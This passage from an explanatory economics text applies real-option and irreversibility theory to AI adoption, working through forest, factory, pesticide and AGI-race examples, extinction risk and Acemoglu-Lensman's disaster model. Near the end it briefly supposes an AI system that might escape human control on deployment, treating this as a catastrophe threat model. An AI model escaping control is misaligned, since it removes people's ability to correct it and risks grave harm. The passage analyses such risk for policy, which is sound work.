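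The forest planner would have a similar problem if waiting might lead the legislature to turn the forest into a permanent park. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 20 × (1 − q), and she should log today if q is above 50%. A pause in AI development that society could never lift would be irreversible in the same way. The deaths that AI might have prevented during a pause are also permanent, but they don't prevent society from choosing later whether to develop AI.

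When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they may also mean that the species was unique and that money doesn't measure what they valued in it. Sunstein takes this idea from environmental ethics. He doesn't think it makes a species infinitely valuable or implies any particular policy. Someone who thinks of humanity this way would object to Jones's cutoff itself, because it puts extinction and consumption on a single scale. Waiting for better estimates of the risk wouldn't answer that objection.

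### Human extinction

Unlike extinction, a technology that society can't withdraw, perhaps because thousands of people have copies of it, still leaves society with many choices. It can regulate the technology, build defences against it and compensate the people it harms. If the technology has the same payoffs as logging, and these measures would reduce the total loss from a bad outcome from 40 to 20, adopting it at once is worth 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 20 = 20, the same as waiting to find out whether the outcome would be bad. The ability to adapt then removes the whole advantage of waiting, even though the technology can't be withdrawn.

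Extinction leaves nobody to adapt, and it also removes all the choices people would have made about everything else. A model with only one decision leaves out the value of those choices. In the AI example, the chance to learn and decide in ten years raises the value of a future that starts without AI from 325 to 335.1. If a pandemic wiped out humanity today, the loss would therefore be 335.1 rather than 325. The difference is small because the example contains only one open question, while a real society has many.

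Extinction also leaves no one to learn from it. A planner who logs the wrong forest can't bring it back, but she knows better the next time. Much of what people know about dangerous technologies comes from accidents that did permanent damage but left survivors who changed what they did afterwards.

Suppose a technology will bring either a gain of 4 in each of ten regions or a loss of 4 in each, with equal probability. Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected value of zero. Trying it in one region first is worth 18, because the trial itself breaks even on average and there is a 50% chance of a further gain of 36 in the other nine. Now suppose that a bad trial destroys all ten regions, at a loss of 100, so that nobody is left to use the information it still provides. The trial is then worth ½ × 40 − ½ × 100 = −30.

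For the same reason, an off switch doesn't necessarily make AI reversible. In the forest table, logging at once is best when the planner can undo it and will learn the truth, because she is certain to reach the second period and can then act on bad news. A planner who could switch AI off at any time would be in that position only if she could count on a survivable signal, meaning evidence of danger that arrives while a decision-maker still exists and can act on it.

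The larger the possible loss, the more reliable the warning must be to justify going ahead. In a variant of the forest example, the bad outcome causes a loss of L unless a warning arrives in time for the planner to withdraw without loss. If s is the probability that the warning comes in time, going ahead at once is worth 30 − ½ × (1 − s) × L, while waiting for evidence from elsewhere is worth 20. With a loss of 40, the planner should go ahead if s is above 50%. With a loss of 1,000, s has to be above 98%. If she could learn about the technology only by using it, waiting would be worth nothing, but with a loss of 1,000 she would still need s to be above 94% before trying it.

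## The option to wait in investment theory

A company considering building a factory has much the same problem as the forest planner. It can't get its money back once it has built, and next year it may know more about whether the factory will be profitable. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the company's opportunity to invest as a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment whenever it chooses. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, says that a company "kills" its option when it invests. The full cost of a factory therefore includes the value of the option.

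### A factory that can wait a year

In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of $1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $10 today.

The average future price is $200. If the company builds now, the factory's net present value (all future income in today's money, minus the cost) is

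−1,600 + 200 + 10 × 200 = $600.

Business students learn to invest whenever this number is positive. But the company could also wait a year and build only if the price rises, which is worth

½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 10 × 300) = $773.

Waiting is better by $173. Delay alone would cost the company about $55, because it would miss a $200 sale but save $145 by paying the $1,600 a year later. Waiting also lets the company see the price before it builds. If the price falls, the company can avoid a loss of $455 in today's money by not building. The price has a 50% chance of falling, so this information is worth $227 on average.

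Siddiqui works through this example in the lecture slides *TIØ 1* and finds that the company should build at once only if the factory costs less than $1,283. The factory is worth $2,200, so its value has to be at least about 1.7 times its cost. Insurance wouldn't change the decision. The company could sell 11 widgets in advance at $200 each, and its gain or loss on that contract would exactly cancel any change in the factory's value. Building now would still be worth $600 and waiting $773, so the advantage of waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion.

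### Two meanings of option value

In the factory example, Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the $173 that the company gains by waiting instead of building now. Quasi-option value is the $227 that the information is worth to a company that waits. Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author in 1974, argued in 2000 that the two concepts are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) replied that they differ by a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when no information arrives. Here it is −$55, and adding it to the $227 gives the $173, allowing for rounding.

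In the earlier AI example, quasi-option value is 10.1 and pure postponement value is −3, so the planner gains only about 7 by waiting.

### How far value must exceed cost

Most uncertainty doesn't disappear after a year. Pindyck explains a model by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel in which the value of a project, V, moves up and down at random forever. The company always knows the current value but never the future one, and it can pay a fixed cost, I, to carry out the project whenever it likes. It should invest only when V reaches

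V* = I × β/(β − 1), where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is volatility, the typical size of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is a finished project's yearly income as a share of its value. A company that waits goes without this income.

The number β measures how heavily the company should discount a payment that depends on the project becoming more valuable. A dollar that arrives when the value first climbs from V to V* is worth (V/V*)^β today. A company that waits for the value to reach V* therefore has an option worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β. A higher target brings a bigger profit but usually takes longer to reach, and the V* in the formula balances the two to make the option as valuable as possible.

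If volatility is 20% and the interest and payout rates are both 4%, then σ² is 0.04 and r − δ is zero. This gives β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If a project costs $1 million and is now worth $1.5 million, investing today earns $500,000. Waiting until its value reaches $2 million is worth $1 million × (1.5/2)², or $562,500, today.

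| Volatility | Payout rate | β | Value must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.4 × cost |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 × cost |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.8 × cost |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 × cost |

Greater volatility makes the option more valuable and investment less likely. A higher payout rate has the opposite effect, because waiting then means giving up more income. In the mid-1980s, when the oil price fell and became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but spent less on developing them. Pindyck thinks the greater volatility explains this.

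### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

Volatility can bring good or bad surprises, but only the bad ones give the company a reason to wait. Economists call this the bad news principle and credit it to Ben Bernanke. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) argues that investors weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they would gain by waiting. In the working paper behind that article, Bernanke (1980) shows that investors should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake.

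Delaying the factory costs the company $55 but avoids a 50% chance of a $455 mistake, so the company should wait. Changing the two possible prices shows which of them matters to this decision.

| High price | Low price | Build now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $100 | $600 | $773 | $173 |
| $500 | $100 | $1,600 | $1,773 | $173 |
| $300 | $0 | $100 | $773 | $673 |
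| $300 | $150 | $850 | $795 | −$55 |

Raising the high price to $500 makes the factory much more attractive but doesn't change the gain from waiting, because if the price turns out high, the company will own a factory whether it builds now or next year. Lowering the low price to zero almost quadruples the gain. If the low price is $150, the factory pays for itself even after bad news, so the company would build regardless of what it learned and shouldn't wait.

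Under the same rule, Jones's AI planner should also wait, since she loses about 5 units by delaying ten years and avoids an average loss of 12. But the size of the good outcome matters more to her than to the factory owner. The owner misses one $200 sale by waiting a year, however high the price goes afterwards, whereas a society that waits ten years for AI goes without ten years of its benefits, and so loses more by waiting when those benefits are larger.

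### Whether the theory transfers to AI

The factory owner learns the price of widgets for free, on a known date and without error. No market price measures the danger of AI in a comparable way. Share prices are a poor substitute, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

Markets also provide the discount rate in Pindyck's formula. If a company can find traded assets whose prices move exactly with the value of its project, it can work out what the option is worth without deciding how much it dislikes risk. Without such assets, Pindyck says, no theory determines the right discount rate. For a project whose value has 20% volatility and no trend, the company would wait until the project is worth 2.6 times its cost if the discount rate is 2%, but only 1.6 times if the rate is 8%. Because the multiple depends so heavily on the discount rate, we shouldn't expect a precise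 one for AI.

The factory owner can also lose no more than the $1,600 she invested. Suppose the low price came with a chemical leak that did $10,000 of damage in today's money. Building now would be worth 600 − 5,000 = −$4,400, but waiting would still be worth $773, because she wouldn't build after bad news. The possibility of losing more than the investment therefore strengthens the case for waiting, provided the news is reliable. If she had a 15% chance of mistaking the bad situation for the good one, waiting and then building after apparently good news would be worth nothing.

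Private companies may leave harm to the public out of their calculations. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply real options to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at any intellectual task. In their model, a firm or government agency keeps paying for research until it launches a product or gives up. The product's expected profits jump after breakthroughs and drop sharply after backlashes. The developer may delay the launch to improve the product or wait for better market conditions. But it considers only its own profits, so a danger to the public affects the launch only if it leads to regulation or drives away customers.

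An option to wait is worth less if a rival can take it away, and nobody has an exclusive option to build advanced AI. Companies often get their investment opportunities from a patent or a piece of land, which lets them wait without losing them. If the widget market had room for only one factory and a rival might build it during the year, waiting would be worth $773 multiplied by the chance that the rival didn't build, so the company should build at once if it thought the rival had more than a 22% chance of getting there first. In the model with β = 2, a 10% chance each year of losing the opportunity to a rival reduces the multiple from 2 to about 1.5.

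### A race with a shared catastrophe

A company that loses the widget market to a rival at least avoids the risk of building a bad factory, but a country that lets a rival deploy AGI first might still be destroyed if the deployment causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies this situation as a pre-emption game, in which each player chooses when to act and can gain by acting first.

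Two identical players can each pay a cost I to deploy AGI. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, which goes entirely to whoever deployed it. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The probability of safety rises with the time spent on safety research, but at any given moment it is the same for both players. The payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

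The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Tan gives no estimates for these quantities, so suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is 30, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
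|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −6 | −186 |
| Rival deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first has a negative expected value in both columns, but it is always 14 units better than letting the rival deploy first. With the smaller catastrophe, players will deploy for any prize above 12.5, although they expect a loss unless the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region". The larger catastrophe widens it, because the break-even prize rises to 262.5 while the deployment threshold stays at 12.5.

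This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival will deploy AGI anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, Tan assigns waiting a value of zero because a side that doesn't attack preserves the peace, so a more destructive war does deter a first strike. If the AGI rival will deploy only with probability p, waiting is worth −20p in the first column, which is better than −6 if p is below 30%. In the second column, waiting is better if p is below 93%. A larger catastrophe therefore does restrain players, unless they are almost certain that the rival will go ahead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a study for the research organisation RAND, likewise find that cooperation can be stable when a catastrophe would cost more than the first mover gains. Tan replies that their game describes the time before a race begins, while in an ongoing race each side takes the other's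 progress for granted.

Tan also predicts that non-fatal disasters, often called warning shots, won't stop the race on their own. A disaster may convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of their decisions. A disaster could even speed them up if each believes its own AGI would be safer. If a player thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 75%, it will deploy for a prize as small as 6.25, instead of 12.5. If a disaster then doubles its estimate of D to 200, it will deploy even for no prize, just to prevent the rival from going first.

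A warning shot might also teach the players that AGI is less likely to be safe, and that probability, π, doesn't cancel out. With a prize of 30 and a cost of 10, neither player wants to deploy first if π is below one-third. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for disasters that show how bad a failure would be, and weaker for those that show how likely one is. Tan also accepts that a severe enough disaster could lead governments to change the payoffs.

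One way to change them is to penalize the player who deploys unsafe AGI but not the rival. A planner who cares about both players counts the catastrophe twice and would deploy only for a prize above (10 + 2 × 20)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan shows that a penalty of 2D, here 200, raises the players' own threshold to the same level. At a prize of 30, deploying first is then worth −46, compared with −20 for letting the rival do it, so neither player wants to go first. With these numbers, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize also raises the threshold to 62.5.

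A penalty due only after extinction would deter nobody, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but says that a smaller sum would still help. This version of the scheme needs less money than Tan's formula implies, because the formula assumes that the developer pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance of happening. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, a deposit of 40 deters the developer as strongly as a 20% chance of losing 200.

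In another respect, Tan's penalty may be too low. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves explicitly pricing the option to wait for later research. The planner in the model deploys as soon as the expected benefits cover the expected costs, the rule that Dixit and Pindyck reject for irreversible investments. If the prize fluctuated like the project with β = 2, and the probability of safety stayed at 80%, the planner would wait for a prize of 125 instead of 62.5. Under Tan's formula, the penalty would then need to be 450 to make the players wait as long as the planner would.

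## When expected learning justifies less caution

The factory owner and the forest planner face all-or-nothing choices, and the prospect of information can only make them more willing to wait. But society can use many technologies a little today and increase or reduce that use later. If people can cut back after bad news, using a technology today may do less harm, so a planner who expects to learn may do best to use more of it now.

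### Using more today because use can fall tomorrow

Suppose a planner chooses how much of a new pesticide farmers use in each of two periods, x1 and x2. Using an amount x brings a benefit of x − x²/2, which is greatest at x = 1. The pesticide stays in the soil, so the damage depends on total use. The planner wants the highest expected value of

x1 − x1²/2 + x2 − x2²/2 − (θ/2)(x1 + x2)²,

where θ (theta) is 0 if the pesticide is harmless and 2 if it is harmful, with even odds.

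If she will never learn θ, she can treat it as 1, its average. Per unit, a little more use today adds 1 − x1 in benefit and x1 + x2 in expected damage. The same trade-off applies in the second period, so x1 and x2 are equal, and the benefit equals the damage when both are 1/3.

Suppose she learns θ before she chooses x2. If the pesticide is harmless, she sets x2 at 1. If it is harmful, her best choice is x2 = (1 − 2x1)/3, and each extra unit used today adds damage of 2(x1 + x2), or 2(1 + x1)/3. The chance of harm is 50%, so the expected damage per extra unit is (1 + x1)/3. This equals the benefit of 1 − x1 when x1 = 1/2. Because she expects to learn θ, she uses 50% more today than she would otherwise.

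The planner who will learn does this because she can limit total use. At x1 = 1/3, the planner who never learns expects another unit of use to cause damage of 2/3. The planner who will learn expects that unit to cause damage of 4/9, because she would cut x2 to 1/9 after bad news and so keep the soil cleaner.

The answer changes if use can't fall, perhaps because farmers switch to crops that need the pesticide. After bad news, the planner is then stuck with x2 = x1. At x1 = 1/3, the direct damage from another unit today is again 2/3 on average, which equals its benefit. But using that unit today also means she must use another one tomorrow, even if she knows by then that it does more harm than good. The resulting net harm averages 1/3, so she reduces today's use to 3/11, or about 0.27.

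| | Use today | Later use if harmless | Later use if harmful | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learns and can cut use | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Learns but can't cut use | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Information makes the planner better off whether or not she can cut use later. It justifies more use today if she can cut use by more than a third, and less if she can't cut it by that much. At exactly a third, the two effects cancel and she chooses 1/3 today, as she would if she were never going to learn.

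A planner who wrongly expects to be able to cut use later has lower expected welfare (0.31) than one who expects to learn nothing (0.33). She chooses 1/2 today and, after bad news, has to use another 1/2.

### A general test

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows how to tell whether expected learning raises or lowers use of a technology today. The direction depends on how the value of slightly more use today varies with the probability that the technology is harmful. Better information raises today's use if the graph of this relationship curves upwards (is convex) and lowers it if the graph curves downwards (is concave). If the graph does neither throughout, the effect depends on what the planner learns.

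The next table shows the future cost to the planner of using another unit of pesticide today, when x1 is 1/3. A cost is a negative value, so the curvature reverses.

| Probability that the pesticide is harmful | Later cost if use can be cut | Later cost if use can't fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 2.00 |

A planner who won't learn faces the cost in the middle row. A planner who will learn the truth is equally likely to face the cost in the top or bottom row. If she can cut use, those two costs average 0.44, so her expected cost of today's use is lower than that of the planner who won't learn. If use can't fall, they average 1.00, so her expected cost is higher.

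Epstein also applies the test to a planner who can turn any fraction of her farmland into highways but can't turn highways back into farmland. If each period's welfare depends only on the land available in that period, better information leads her to pave less today, but only when the information could affect whether she paves more later. If she would pave no more after either of two reports, being able to tell them apart wouldn't change what she does today.

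The pesticide differs from the highway because its residue harms people later even if they can still choose any level of use. Today's decision affects the planner's future welfare as well as her future options, and the original irreversibility theorem covers only the loss of options.

*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy, 1984) formalises what it means to keep options open and relates the value of flexibility to how much people expect to learn. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that, under Jones and Ostroy's definition, one position is more flexible than another if it gives access to more positions later at any given cost. By this standard, using less pesticide today increases flexibility if use can't fall later. If use can move freely, every later level is available whatever today's level is, so using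 less today doesn't keep any extra options open.

It isn't always obvious which choice is more flexible. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and can't change their number later. It hires workers after learning more. Expecting better information may lead the firm to buy fewer machines or more, depending on how easily workers can replace them. Narain and colleagues argue that both results are consistent with the irreversibility effect. If workers can easily replace machines, owning fewer machines lets the firm vary its output more. If they can't, the firm needs more machines to be able to expand.

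Expected learning can justify less caution even when today's choice affects only future options. Freixas and Laffont (1984) proved that better information never leads a planner to preserve less if her expected welfare has a single peak as she preserves more. Their counterexample, which Narain and colleagues reproduce, has more than one peak. In one possible state of the world, the benefit of preserved land rises and falls repeatedly, with peaks at about 3.1 and 9.4 units. In the other, more land is always better. Without information, the planner preserves 8.9 units, close to the second peak. If she will learn which state she is in, she preserves only 7.9, because she can later reduce the preserved land to the first peak if the first state occurs. Narain and colleagues call this an unusual problem, and it is hard to think of a real technology with benefits like these.

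### Lasting pollution and wasted safety investment

Climate change is a more realistic case, in which both emissions and spending on equipment to reduce them can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between the two. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage is lasting and severe, or spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

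In the pesticide example, a rule that use can fall but never rise can represent sunk safety investment. If the pesticide turns out to be harmless, the planner cannot raise use above today's low level. She therefore chooses x1 = 0.6, even more than the 0.5 she would choose if use could move freely. If use can neither rise nor fall, information is useless and she returns to 1/3. A pause in AI development that would be hard to lift works like the rule against later increases, so it gives the planner a reason to allow more AI today than she would if she could adjust the restrictions freely.

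Being unable to remove pollution makes the planner more cautious, but the prospect of learning may still lead her to use more pesticide today. Suppose the pesticide has a 25% chance of being harmful with θ = 4 and is otherwise harmless, so the average θ is still 1. If the planner could clean up the soil later at a cost, which means choosing a negative x2, she would use 0.67 today. If the most she can do later is stop using the pesticide, she uses 0.50 today, which is still more than the 0.33 she would choose without any prospect of learning.

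Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's curvature conditions. The pesticide example suggests why. As the probability of harm rises, the planner plans to use less later, so the cost of today's use rises more and more slowly. Once she plans to stop completely, she can't cut further, and the cost starts rising faster again. The graph of cost against probability therefore bends one way and then the other. Economists can't conclude from the irreversibility effect alone that the prospect of better climate science justifies deeper emissions cuts now.

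### Prudence and risk aversion

In the pesticide example, the damage is a separate loss that the planner subtracts from her benefits. If the damage instead makes people poorer, learning also affects how much they value their future consumption. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study this case to see whether economics supports the Precautionary Principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

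Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that start with the same beliefs about a possibly toxic product, but only one of which expects scientists to learn more. Both consume c1 of the product today and c2 later. A share s of today's consumption is still toxic in the second period, and each toxic unit does an uncertain amount of harm, h. Welfare is

u(c1) + v(c2 − h × (s·c1 + c2)),

where u and v are the utilities of the two periods. The question is whether the society that expects to learn should consume less today.

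Whether expected learning justifies less caution depends on risk aversion and prudence. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles. Its absolute coefficient, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. Its absolute coefficient, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strong that tendency is.

People can be risk averse without being prudent. Suppose someone will consume either 0.5 or 1.5 next year, with equal probability, instead of 1 for certain. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², which averages 2.2 under the gamble and 1 without it, so she saves more because of the risk. If the value of an extra unit fell linearly, say as 2 − c, it would average 1 in both cases. She would still dislike the gamble, but it would give her no reason to save more.

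Expected learning has two effects on consumption today, which Gollier and colleagues call the wealth effect and the precautionary effect. The wealth effect arises because society will be able to choose c2 better, so it expects to be richer and has less reason to limit consumption now. Its strength depends on risk aversion. The precautionary effect arises because society will also react to the news, consuming a lot if the product seems safe and little if it doesn't. This makes its future less predictable, so a prudent society consumes less today.

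The precautionary effect is stronger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, P > 2A. With constant relative risk aversion, the type of utility in Jones's models, marginal utility is c^(−γ). This gives

A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c.

P is therefore greater than 2A if γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ < 1. When γ is below 1, expecting to learn makes society consume less of the product today. The two effects cancel under log utility, where γ = 1, and society consumes more when γ is above 1. For some other utility functions, whether society consumes more or less also depends on the particular risk and on what scientists might find.

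Gollier and colleagues check this with a simulation in which people can also consume 100 units of something safe. With γ = 0.5, the best level of consumption today falls from 10 to 4 as the expected information improves. If society also can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption falls to less than 2. With log utility, information has no effect unless that constraint matters. Many climate models use log utility, which may be one reason learning made little difference to policy in those models.

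With γ = 2, information increases consumption today as long as the constraint doesn't matter. When it does, the two forces oppose each other, and slightly better information can raise or lower consumption, depending on how good the information already is. Narain and colleagues object that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. The simulation partly supports them, because information sometimes encourages caution even when γ is 2.

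### Risk aversion or reluctance to wait

γ measures risk aversion, but in ordinary utility functions it also measures how much people dislike consumption that varies over time. Epstein analyses a saver for whom these two roles are hard to separate. She divides her wealth between three periods and will learn more about the return on her second-period savings before she chooses them.

Suppose she doesn't discount the future, her first-period savings earn nothing, and her second-period savings will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter. With γ = 0.5, expecting to learn which will happen raises the share of wealth she saves in the first period from 71.9% to 73.8%. With γ = 2, it lowers the share from 71.1% to 70.3%. Saving keeps her options open, so the irreversibility effect holds for γ = 0.5 and fails for γ = 2, though the changes are small.

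Narain and colleagues simulate the same problem with preferences that separate the two roles of γ. If people's elasticity of intertemporal substitution (their willingness to shift consumption between periods) is above 1, learning never reduces first-period saving, however risk averse they are. If it is below 1, learning can reduce saving even when risk aversion is low. The failure therefore comes from a reluctance to shift consumption over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

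This finding doesn't help someone who wants to use γ = 2 in an ordinary utility function, because that also sets the elasticity at 1/2. The evidence also doesn't settle the right value of γ. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of around 30.

### Why γ above 1 doesn't reverse the extinction result

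In the earlier AI example, with γ = 2, expecting to learn made Jones's planner wait. The condition on prudence might seem to imply that it should make her adopt AI more readily when γ is above 1, the range Jones prefers.

The results are consistent because Jones's adoption decision is all-or-nothing and irreversible. For such decisions, Epstein proves that better information never favours the irreversible option, whatever the utility function. As with the forest, information can add value only if society waits. γ affects how much waiting is worth, but no value of γ makes better information a reason to adopt sooner.

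Repeating the earlier calculation for different values of γ confirms this. The table again gives the highest average risk at which the planner should adopt immediately, if dangerous AI carries a 40% risk of extinction.

| γ | If she never learns more | If she learns the truth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 36% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Learning lowers the cutoff in every row. In Gollier and colleagues' model, people survive the damage but are poorer, so it matters a great deal how much they value an extra unit of consumption. After extinction, nobody is left to value it. The condition on prudence is therefore more relevant to AI harms that reduce incomes without killing everyone, such as damage that grows as businesses rely on a faulty system. If society could limit that damage by using the system less, expected learning would justify more use today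 when γ = 2.

### Extinction before or after the correction

Society could also adopt AI gradually, as farmers might adopt the pesticide. The effect of expected learning on caution then depends on whether extinction could happen before society can cut back.

Suppose the benefits of use are the same as for the pesticide, but each unit of AI use carries an immediate extinction risk of either zero or 20%, with equal probability. If humanity survives both periods, its future is worth another 5 units. A planner who will learn the risk after the first period stops using AI if it is dangerous, so survival is worth 5 in that case. The expected loss from another unit of use today is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5, and she chooses x1 = 0.50.

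A planner who never learns the risk would use about 0.53 in the second period, even if AI is dangerous. Surviving the first period is then worth only 4.86 to her in the dangerous case, because she might still die in the second. She has slightly less to lose in the first period, so she chooses x1 = 0.51.

The difference is small, but its direction doesn't depend on the numbers. Better decisions after the first period can only make survival more valuable, which increases the expected loss from a given chance of extinction today. They come too late to reduce the risk society has already taken. Learning therefore never justifies more use when the harm from today's use would occur before anyone could respond to what they learned.

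Total use can also cause extinction after a delay. Suppose extinction can happen only at the end of the second period, with probability θ(x1 + x2)²/40, and would destroy a future worth 20 units. The expected loss is then (θ/2)(x1 + x2)², the same as the damage in the pesticide example. If the planner will learn θ and can then cut use, she again chooses 0.50 today instead of 0.33. The overall probability of extinction still falls, from 1.1% to 0.6%, because she stops using AI if it is dangerous.

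Expecting to learn also justifies more use today only if the danger rises faster than total use. If every unit added the same risk, using less tomorrow wouldn't make today's unit any safer, so expecting to learn wouldn't change today's use. And if today's use might already make extinction unavoidable, later cuts could come too late to prevent it.

Gradual reliance on AI in government or the economy might create a delayed danger of this kind, provided people noticed it and could still manage without AI. Deploying a system that might immediately escape human control is much closer to the case where extinction comes before the correction.

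The planner also has to be right that she can cut use later. If she chooses 0.50 today and then finds that she can't reduce it, the overall probability of extinction is 2.5%, more than twice what it would have been if she hadn't expected to learn anything.

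## Learning that comes with time alone

The planner in the pesticide example learns the whole truth on a known date. Evidence about a new technology is more likely to build up slowly, and much of it may be just another year without serious trouble. In a model published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman work out what a planner should do as such evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo class it as a model of learning by waiting alone, because the planner learns equally fast however many people use the technology.

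### Two technologies and a possible disaster

The economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, QO, grows at rate gO, and the new one's quality, QN, grows at a faster rate, gN. A sector produces QO a year with the old technology and αQN with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

The new technology may have many harmful uses. If it does, they come to light on a random date, with hazard rate λ, in what Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology does damage of δQN a year, for example through disinformation or cyberattacks. The damage grows with QN because a more capable system can do more harm when people misuse it. A sector can stop the damage by going back to the old technology, but with probability η it cannot switch back. Schools, for instance,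 might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

A disaster does not harm sectors that still use the old technology, so a planner who delays adoption can safely wait to see whether one occurs.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. Suppose 20 out of 100 new technologies are dangerous and λ is 10% a year. After ten years, 7.4 of the 20 have still not revealed themselves, and all 80 safe ones have been quiet too. The probability that a quiet technology is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 7.4/87.4, or 8.4%. In general,

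μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ),

where μ′ is the yearly rate of change in μ. If λ is low, a quiet year is weak evidence and μ falls slowly. It also changes slowly when μ is close to 0 or 1, because the planner is then nearly certain already.

She should use the new technology in a sector when

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)].

The left side is the extra output from a year of use, and the right side is the expected loss. The chance per year that a disaster strikes is μλ, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The square bracket is the loss from being stuck. Its first term is the value of the output that the old technology would have produced from then on. (If the discount rate is ρ, an income that grows at rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) times its current level.) Its second term is the value of what the sector produces instead, minus the damage. If δ is larger than α, this value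 is negative, so subtracting it increases the loss.

The condition is a version of Bernanke's bad news principle. It weighs the extra output lost by waiting a year against the risk of making a bad decision that can't be reversed.

### One sector, year by year

In this example, a sector has α = 1, δ = 2 and η = 0.5. The discount rate is 5%, λ is 10%, and the planner initially puts a 20% probability on a disaster coming. The new technology starts out 10% better than the old one and improves by 3% a year, while the old one improves by 2%. The last two columns of the table are percentages of what the old technology would produce in that year.

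| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Gain from using the new technology | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 16% | 60% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 22% | 40% |
| 14.4 | 5.6% | 27% | 27% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 34% | 16% |

She adopts after 14.4 years. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 76% chance that the danger will have been discovered by then, while the sector is still safe.

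If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the planner waits slightly longer, 14.9 years, before adopting it.

| Growth of the new technology | Years until adoption | Probability of a coming disaster at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 16.1 | 4.7% |
| 3% | 14.4 | 5.6% |
| 3.5% | 14.0 | 5.8% |
| 4% | 14.9 | 5.3% |
| 4.5% | 18.3 | 3.9% |
| 4.9% | 30.0 | 1.2% |

With faster growth, the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, which favours early adoption, but the damage in a stuck sector also grows faster. The first effect is stronger up to growth of about 3.5%. At year 14.4, growth of 4% rather than 3% raises the yearly gain from 27% to 47% of the old technology's output. It also raises the total discounted damage in a stuck sector from 97 to 180 times that output, because the rate at which discounted damage shrinks, ρ − gN, falls from 2% to 1% a year. The expected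 loss rises from 27% to 50%, which exceeds the gain, so the planner isn't ready to adopt.

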